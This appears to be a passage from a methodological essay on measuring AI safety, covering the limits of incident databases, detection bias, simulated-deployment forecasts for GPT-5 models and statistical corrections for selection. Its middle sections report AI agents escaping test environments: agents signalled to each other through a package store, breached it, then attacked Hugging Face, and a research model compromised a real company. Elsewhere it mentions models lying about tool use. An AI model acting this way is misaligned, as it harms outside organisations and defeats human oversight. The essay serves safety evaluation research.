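Later work on ecosystems is also cautious. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) give their conclusion in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. In their review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) describe the signs as necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition of the kind the theory covers, and add that some collapses happen without the slow recovery that produces the signs. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that researchers judge signals in simulation studies after the outcome is known, whereas conservation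 managers have to act before anyone knows what will happen to the species.

### What AI incident databases contain

AI researchers who want to test a warning sign face a similar problem, because the main public records list harmful events. The AI Incident Database, a public archive maintained by human editors, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, compared with 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically from news in several languages. Its monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

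These totals keep changing as editors add older cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. Incident 1783 is dated 22 April 2026 on the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, so editors must have added it after July. The most recent months will therefore tend to look safer than they were.

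*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five requirements for including a case. The case must involve a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, and harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source must support the essential facts. The database records allegations as well as established facts.

A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors also normally leave out errors that occur only in testing and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited.

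These rules suit an archive of harm, but they exclude most of the cases needed to test a warning sign. An analyst can use the database to count the recorded incidents that followed a certain sign, but not to find how often the same sign appeared and no incident followed.

Restricting the analysis to serious incidents is also difficult. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents from the database, with ten ratings per incident. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but a sign that seems to predict severe harm when one reviewer rates the incidents might not when another does.

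### Why counts are not rates

Recorded incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, and the same share of incidents reached the database, incidents per use fell by 22%. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, or how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong.

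The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The OECD observes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor measure of risk, because more articles about AI investment would lower it without making any system safer. Aviation has a better denominator in passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

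An incident rate may mislead even when it has a good denominator, such as miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) discusses a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The study could compare crash rates with those of human drivers because it had the mileage, which public crash databases lack. But the comparison also depends on where and in what conditions the cars drove, and severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. For AI agents, it isn't clear what unit should replace the mile, since a short conversation and a day of unsupervised work offer very different opportunities for harm.

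### Why careful developers can look worse

The number of recorded incidents equals the number that occur multiplied by the share that someone detects and reports. If one developer's agents break their rules 20 times in a year and its staff detect and report 90% of the cases, it records 18 incidents. A less careful developer with 50 cases that detects and reports 20% of them records only 10. This detection bias can also hide progress. If the second developer halved its cases to 25 and raised its detection and reporting rate to 80%, its count would double to 20.

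Detection bias can also make a useless warning sign look useful. Suppose 10% of models with the sign misbehave, and so do 10% of models without it. Developers watch the models with the sign more closely, so they catch 90% of the misbehaving models in that group, compared with 30% in the other. They will then record misbehaviour in 9% of models with the sign and 3% of models without it.

Incentives affect how many incidents are reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. Companies may stay silent if they expect a fine, and regulators may avoid collecting reports that could make them look bad. The US aviation regulator deals with this by having NASA run its voluntary reporting system,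 because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can keep reports anonymous. If AI developers had a similar channel, reports would probably increase even if AI had not become more dangerous.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on it before the developer of the AI agents responsible did. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. According to an earlier article in Fortune (2026), Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July as the work of unknown AI agents, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own.

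*OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an automated summary in the OECD's monitor, dates the breach to 11 to 13 July and states that OpenAI didn't detect it for days. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed it either, the incident might have been recorded much later or not at all.

Anthropic itself disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, some dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case in the AI Incident Database, a research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and compromised a real company's application. It reportedly stopped after identifying the target as real. In another, a software package ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so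 it was available.

The database lists the first of these cases under 30 July, the day of the disclosure. An analyst who took that as the date of the event could place the event up to three months too late. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's confirmation. If publicity about Hugging Face led other developers to search their old logs, the cluster of incidents in July partly reflects those searches.

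In all these cases the harm occurred before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. A study linking released models' test scores to later incidents would omit this model. The number of users would also be the wrong measure of exposure, because the risk depended on how many test runs gave agents tools and a possible way out of the test environment.

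The company's timeline starts even earlier, with a training run on 7 May. Because the timeline mentions a reward signal, Willison infers that the company was training the model and not just evaluating a finished one. If so, a warning that depends on the final tests before release would come too late for this kind of incident.

The cases also show that counts vary widely with the unit used. Hugging Face attributed about 17,600 actions to the agents, and most of the actions failed. The AI Incident Database records the episode as one incident with 12 reports, and the title of one report mentions a compromised customer at a second technology company.

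### Lists of signs drawn up afterwards

OpenAI's technical report on the attack includes a section on relevant earlier activity. In May, agents used Artifactory, a store for software packages, in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They later used another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to leave their closed environment and reach Hugging Face.

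Someone who lists warning signs based on this history can reasonably claim that these events happened and may help explain the attack. A developer doesn't need statistics to conclude that it should repair Artifactory and stop agents from using it to communicate. The list is also a good source of hypotheses about what to monitor. But it can't show how likely a break-in is after the next unexpected message between agents.

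Suppose developers have run 2,000 large tests of AI agents and four led to break-ins, all after agents had used an unapproved channel. If agents also did this in 40 of the other 1,996 tests, a break-in would have followed the warning sign 4 times out of 44, or 9% of the time. If they did it in 1,000 of the others, the four incident reports would be the same, but a break-in would have followed the sign only 0.4% of the time.

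Four incidents are also too few to show that the sign nearly always comes first. Even if they were a random sample of break-ins, the sign could precede as few as about 47% of all break-ins. Investigators can also choose among many possible signs. If they examined 100 unrelated features, each present in half of all tests, about six would appear in all four incidents by chance.

Hindsight makes this worse. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against assuming a risk was obvious at the time because of information that emerged later. The unexpected messages in May would probably not have qualified for the AI Incident Database on their own, because they stayed inside OpenAI's test environment. They became part of a public account of the incident because a break-in followed. Similar messages that led to nothing may never have been reported publicly.

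A fair test would need cases without a break-in, chosen to suit each sign.

| Sign named after an incident | Cases needed for comparison |
|---|---|
| Agents communicate through an unapproved channel | Tests in which agents did this but never left the closed environment |
| An outage in shared systems | Other outages, including those with ordinary causes |
| An agent scans widely after failing to reach its target | Tests in which an agent failed to reach its target and gave up or reported the failure |

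The comparison also needs similar tests in which the sign never appeared, to show how often break-ins happen without it. Tests in which a safeguard or staff member stopped an agent belong in a separate group, because nobody knows how they would have ended otherwise.

Investigators would have to search all these logs equally thoroughly. After a break-in they may read two months of records line by line, but they have little reason to read the logs of an uneventful test so closely. Suppose agents use unapproved channels in 30% of tests, whether or not a break-in follows, and investigators find every instance in tests with a break-in but only one in five in the others. Investigators would then find this sign in 30% of the tests with a break-in and 6% of the others, although it doesn't help predict break-ins.

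## Study designs that recover the relation

Investigators who search logs after a break-in already know which tests to read closely. Researchers can avoid this by recording a forecast for every case first, then measuring every outcome the same way. OpenAI published such a study in June 2026.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts with a random sample of people's conversations with an existing model. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies to measure the actual rate.

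The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers used conversations with each release to make forecasts for the next, for a total of 60 forecasts for three models. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

The study compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that every rate will match the previous model's. The other is OpenAI's usual test of prohibited content, which uses difficult prompts from real users that had made earlier models misbehave. Because the prompts were chosen for those failures, a newer model can look better on them through regression to the mean alone.

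Replayed conversations also look like ordinary use. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Evaluation awareness should therefore distort the simulation less than it distorts conventional tests.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a log scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 100 to 200. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

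The correlation makes the forecasts look better than they were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. In the published figures for its 20 categories, the actual rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's actual rates, so a forecaster who assumed that the rates would stay the same would have done almost as well.

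A formal comparison for GPT-5.4 also found no overall gain from the simulation over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time. The scoring rule gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so the result depended largely on a few categories.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual rate per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
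|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it forecast a large fall in fabricated facts when the rate rose. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have given a forecast too low by a factor of about 3. With so few large successes and errors, the test is weak evidence for or against the method.

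To trace the source of the large errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that neither the model nor the users' messages differed from real use. Many of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, after changes to the method, a similar replay with GPT-5.5 had a median error of a factor of only 1.2.

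### The cases behind 12 out of 13

Developers may care less about exact rates than about which faults will become more common. On this question, the simulation could be compared with the difficult prompts in 27 cases (nine categories of prohibited content for each of three models).

| Cases | Simulation had the right direction | Difficult prompts had the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 (13) | 12 | 7 |
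| Rate changed by less (14) | 8 | 9 |
| All (27) | 20 | 16 |

The study emphasises the first row, which is reasonable because large changes matter most and the direction of a very small one may be mostly noise. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't expect to be right 12 times out of 13. The key points at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give the success rate as 92% without saying that it applies only to large changes, although the article itself does.

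A developer knows how large a change the simulation predicts. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12. Across all 27 cases, the log-scale correlation between predicted and actual changes is about 0.6. The simulation therefore provides some information about changes, though less than one would infer from 0.91.

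The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts is less certain. In the first row, the simulation was right and the prompts were wrong in five cases. Three of these concerned extremism, where the old and new models both had a failure rate of zero on the prompts. The prompts therefore gave no prediction, and the researchers counted this as an error.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

Researchers who know the outcomes can unintentionally choose the method, categories or score that makes a forecast look good. To prevent this, researchers can preregister a study by filing their forecasts and planned tests in a dated public record. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 went through three stages.

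| Stage | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed on 6 March 2026, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts filed on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| The April forecasts, after the team corrected two errors in the comparison figures | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

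Only the first row tests forecasts made before release, and in that row the simulation did not clearly beat either alternative. The second row is a fair test of the improved method, because the outcomes could not have influenced it. The team found the two errors after seeing the outcomes. In one, someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look much worse than it was. Because the team had filed its plans, readers can see how much each change affected the result.

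A forecast fixed in advance is useful only if someone later checks it. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated, for example, that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would violate the harassment policy if no other safeguards acted on them. By July, OpenAI had changed its method so much that it considered a fair check infeasible. If developers check some forecasts and not others, the published successes may again be a selected sample. They could avoid this by running the old measurement alongside the new one until the check is complete.

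### What the simulation leaves out

The study sampled only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. People who want to misuse a model may well prefer temporary chats. If so, the real rates of some violations would be higher than both the forecast and the recorded rates.

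The same grader also produced the forecasts and the outcomes. If it overlooks a certain kind of deception, that deception is missing from both, so the forecast looks accurate.

OpenAI could replay conversations with a model it has decided to withhold. The results would partly fill the gap that selective labels leave, but nobody could compare them with real use. The method's accuracy can therefore be checked only on models that were good enough to release, and the method may be less accurate for the models that worry developers most.

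Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and other systems. To avoid giving an untested model access to real systems, the researchers had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using coding agents. When the simulator drew on the original record, a copy of the code and other sources, an AI judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. The researchers had improved both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might find signs that this one missed.

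### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting others publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates in real use.

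The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but often not to tell whether a new model is an improvement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a related comparison, in which forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

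Errors were about 37 times as large for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, as for the others. WildChat has few conversations of this kind. Testing models on it could still reveal some new faults, since GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on its prompts at a rate similar to that in real use. But WildChat's users and tasks are too different from today's to predict agents' behavior well.

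Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be measuring general quality instead of dangerous tendencies. No other company supplied rates from real use, so the agreement doesn't show that either ranking predicts outcomes.

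### Recording every candidate and run

The simplest remedy for missing scores is for developers to log every test. A developer can create an entry for each model version before testing it, then record every run, including failed and repeated ones, and what happened to the version afterwards. An analyst could then see, for example, that a published score was the best of ten runs, or that three versions failed before one passed.

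Registration works only if the entries are complete and people make them before they know the results. A developer that registers only promising versions is still selecting, but at an earlier stage. Even a full register can't supply outcomes for models that were never released. It does show how the released models differ from the rest, which the corrections described below depend on.

### Probability sampling

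Reviewers usually can't read every conversation with a model, so they read a sample. In a probability sample, every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, because an analyst can correct for the differences by weighting each selected conversation by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged ones and find 100 harmful, then read a random 900 of the other 90,000 and find 9 harmful. Among the conversations they read, 5.7% are harmful. But each flagged conversation they read represents 10, and each unflagged one represents 100, so the estimated number of harmful conversations is 100 × 10 + 9 × 100 = 1,900, or 1.9% of the total. The monitor missed nearly half of those.

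Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show what can happen when each reply's chance of being sampled is unknown. They used a set of conversations in which people had rated every reply, so the true averages were known. They then drew samples in which replies that the users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, and analysed them as if they were random. As the samples grew, the margins of error shrank but the error did not, so the margins became less and less likely to include the true average.

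Kawano and colleagues also explain how to combine a cheap AI grader with a few human ratings. Suppose the grader flags 4.0% of all conversations as harmful. In a random sample, it flags 4.2% and human reviewers flag 3.0%. The grader's rate in the sample is 1.2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all conversations is 2.8%. If the human reviewers had seen only conversations that prompted complaints, this correction could make the estimate worse.

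Probability sampling removes the bias only for the conversations on the list that reviewers sample from. If the list omits temporary chats, the result doesn't apply to them. Reviewers must also be able to recognise harm from the conversation, which may be impossible if the harm happens weeks later.

### Staged and randomised access

Developers often release a model in stages, which can reveal problems while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI, for example, collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners before releasing GPT-5.5. But a low incident rate among partners the company chose is a poor predictor of the rate after wider release.

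If the company assigned access at random among eligible users, those who got the model early would resemble those who had to wait. It could also assign a safeguard at random and estimate how many incidents it prevents by comparing users with and without it. Random assignment avoids the problem in the asthma example, where higher-risk patients received more care.

The comparison fails if people in one group affect the other, for example by sharing an account or an attack that works. It also needs many cases when incidents are rare. A developer would need about 235,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 incidents per 10,000 sessions. No responsible developer would remove a safeguard at random if a single failure could be catastrophic. Randomisation is most useful for moderate risks and for decisions where either choice would be reasonable.

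### Correcting for range restriction

When selection depended only on the indicator, an analyst can often calculate what the correlation would have been without selection. Let r be the correlation among the selected cases, and let u be the indicator's standard deviation among all cases divided by its standard deviation among the selected cases. The corrected correlation is r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

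Suppose a developer releases the 10% of models with the highest safety scores, and among those models the scores correlate at 0.23 with safety in use. If the scores are normally distributed, u is 2.43. The numerator is 0.23 × 2.43, or 0.56, and the denominator is √(1 + 0.053 × 4.90), or 1.12. The corrected correlation is 0.50.

The formula assumes that a straight line describes the relation over the whole range, with equal scatter around it, and that selection depended only on the score. If developers also considered something else, the correction can increase the error. In the earlier example with two merits, selectors kept the top 10% by X + Z, and a true correlation of +0.20 between X and the outcome became −0.20. The standard deviation of X fell to 0.76, so u is 1.31 and the formula gives −0.26, even further from the true value. An analyst with a record of the total X + Z could recover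 +0.20 by using the covariance formula to add back what selection removed.

Correction also magnifies chance errors. If the correlation of 0.23 came from 30 released models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.54, and correction would widen it to about −0.33 to 0.84.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Weighting can also help when developers, rather than samplers, chose which cases to observe, but the analyst then has to estimate each case's chance of selection from recorded facts.

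Suppose a test flags 100 models, and reviewers rate 50 of them low concern and 50 high concern. They release 45 of the low-concern models, and 9 of those cause harm. They release 15 of the high-concern models, and 9 of those cause harm. The rate of harm among the released models is 18 out of 60, or 30%. To estimate the rate for all 100 flagged models, the analyst multiplies the 9 harmful low-concern models by 50/45 and the 9 harmful high-concern models by 50/15. This gives 10 and 30, for an estimated rate of 40%.

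This is right only if the reviewers released a random selection of the models with each rating. Suppose they also noticed, without recording it, which high-concern models were less dangerous and favored those for release, so that only 3 of the 15 they released caused harm. The weighted estimate would then be 20%, even if the true rate were still 40%. Weighting also fails if the reviewers release no high-concern models, because there are then no outcomes from those models to weight.

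Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. They tested this on intensive care records, using simulated outcomes so they would know the right answer. They made older patients more likely to have a bad outcome and less likely to have it recorded. When a prediction program moved to a hospital with different patients, the combined method had the smallest bias, while methods that corrected for only the missing outcomes or only the different patients could be quite wrong.

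In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston made selection depend on a factor that affected the outcome but was missing from the data. Every method became more biased as this dependence grew. They note that the available data can't show whether such a factor exists.

Lenders have long had the same problem, because they learn only whether the applicants they approved repay. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two common responses. One is to give more weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones, and the other is to extrapolate from approved applicants to predict whether rejected ones would have repaid. Extrapolation doesn't require an approved applicant of exactly the same kind, but its accuracy depends on whether the pattern among approved applicants also holds for rejected ones, whose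 repayment nobody has observed.

### Heckman's model

The economist James Heckman developed a way to correct for selection on unrecorded factors. It requires a variable that affects who is selected but has no other connection with the outcome.

Suppose a developer assigns its models to two reviewers in turn, so that each gets a similar mix. The lenient reviewer releases 90% of the models they receive, and the strict reviewer releases 50%. The lenient reviewer's released models average 52 out of 100 for safe behaviour in use, and the strict reviewer's average 58. The gap suggests that the reviewers can recognise safer models, even if nobody knows how they do it.

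In Heckman's model, the reviewers' unrecorded impressions and the AI models' later behaviour follow a joint normal distribution. Selection then raises the average outcome among released models in proportion to λ, the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share released. λ is 0.195 for the lenient reviewer and 0.798 for the strict one. The strict reviewer's average is 6 points higher and λ is 0.603 higher, so the average rises by about 10 points per unit of λ. If every model were released, λ would be zero and the average would be about 52 − 10 × 0.195, or 50.

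To correct the relation between a test score and the outcome, an analyst calculates λ for each released model from its estimated chance of release. The analyst then regresses the outcome on both the score and λ, which removes the effect of selection from the score's coefficient.

The result is wrong if the strict reviewer gets the riskier models or also demands more safeguards, because the reviewer is then linked to the outcome in another way. Without something like the rota, the correction depends only on the assumed normal curve, and a slightly different curve can give a very different answer. Developers rarely publish who reviewed a model or how strict they were, so outsiders could seldom use this method.

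### Bounds when nothing can be assumed

An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can still work out the best and worst cases. In the first illustration with 200 models, developers released all 100 models that had no warning, and 10% of those caused harm. They also released 60 of the 100 models that had a warning. The lowest possible rate of harm after a warning assumes that none of the 40 withheld models would have caused harm, and the highest assumes that all of them would have.

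| Harmful models among the 60 released with a warning | Lowest possible rate of harm after a warning | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24% | 64% |
| 12 | 12% | 52% |
| 6 | 6% | 46% |
| 3 | 3% | 43% |

In the first two rows, the whole range is above 10%, so the warning predicted harm whatever the withheld models would have done. In the last two rows, the warning could be useful, useless or misleading.

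The range narrows under the mild assumption that the withheld models were at least as dangerous as the released models that had a warning. The lowest possible rate then becomes 10% in the third row and 5% in the fourth. This makes the warning in the third row at worst uninformative, but the fourth row remains undecided.

The gap between the limits equals the share of missing outcomes. If a developer withheld 95 of 100 flagged models, the limits would be 95 percentage points apart. The limits are also correct only if the observed rates are exact, so an analyst with few cases would have to widen them further.

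### Rare catastrophes and a few dozen models

No design can measure the rate of an outcome that has almost never happened. If reviewers examine 700,000 random replies and find no cases of a failure, its rate could still be as high as about 1 in 230,000. OpenAI states that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

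Testers can look for such failures with prompts that make them more likely. If they know how much more likely, they can weight the results to calculate the ordinary rate. This doesn't help with a danger that arises only from a new ability, because old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger it.

The number of models limits a study even more when the question is whether a test score distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. A million conversations with one model give a precise rate for that model, but it is still only one data point in the comparison. If 30 released models cause no catastrophe, the true risk per model could still be almost 10%. Suppose 15 of them had a warning and a 5% risk of catastrophe each, and the other 15 had a 1% risk each. There would be a 40% chance that none of the 30 caused a catastrophe, and in that case the record would not show that the models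 with a warning were five times as risky.

Researchers can study events more frequent than the catastrophe, such as an agent's attempts to leave its test environment. This gives them more data, but they also have to argue that these events predict the catastrophe.

### The order in which to question a reported relation

The order matters because the answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

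1. What population and outcome is the claim about? A correlation among released models with safeguards doesn't answer a question about all candidates without them.
2. Which cases are missing, and why? If chance alone decided, the relation can stand. If the indicator alone decided, the range-restriction correction may be enough. If other recorded facts mattered, weighting may work. Otherwise the analyst needs something like the reviewers' rota, or has to settle for bounds.
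3. Did anyone act on the indicator in a way that changed the outcome? Filling in missing cases won't correct for this. It takes random assignment or separate evidence about how well the precautions work.
4. Did people look equally hard for the outcome in every group?
5. When did the researchers choose the score, the cases and the test? A subset that depends on the outcome, such as rates that turned out to change by a factor of 1.5, needs to appear next to the full result.
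6. How well would a simple forecast have done? For GPT-5.4, the relevant comparison was with the previous model's rates.
7. How precise is the estimate? This is often the first thing people ask, but a larger sample can't correct an error in any of the earlier steps.
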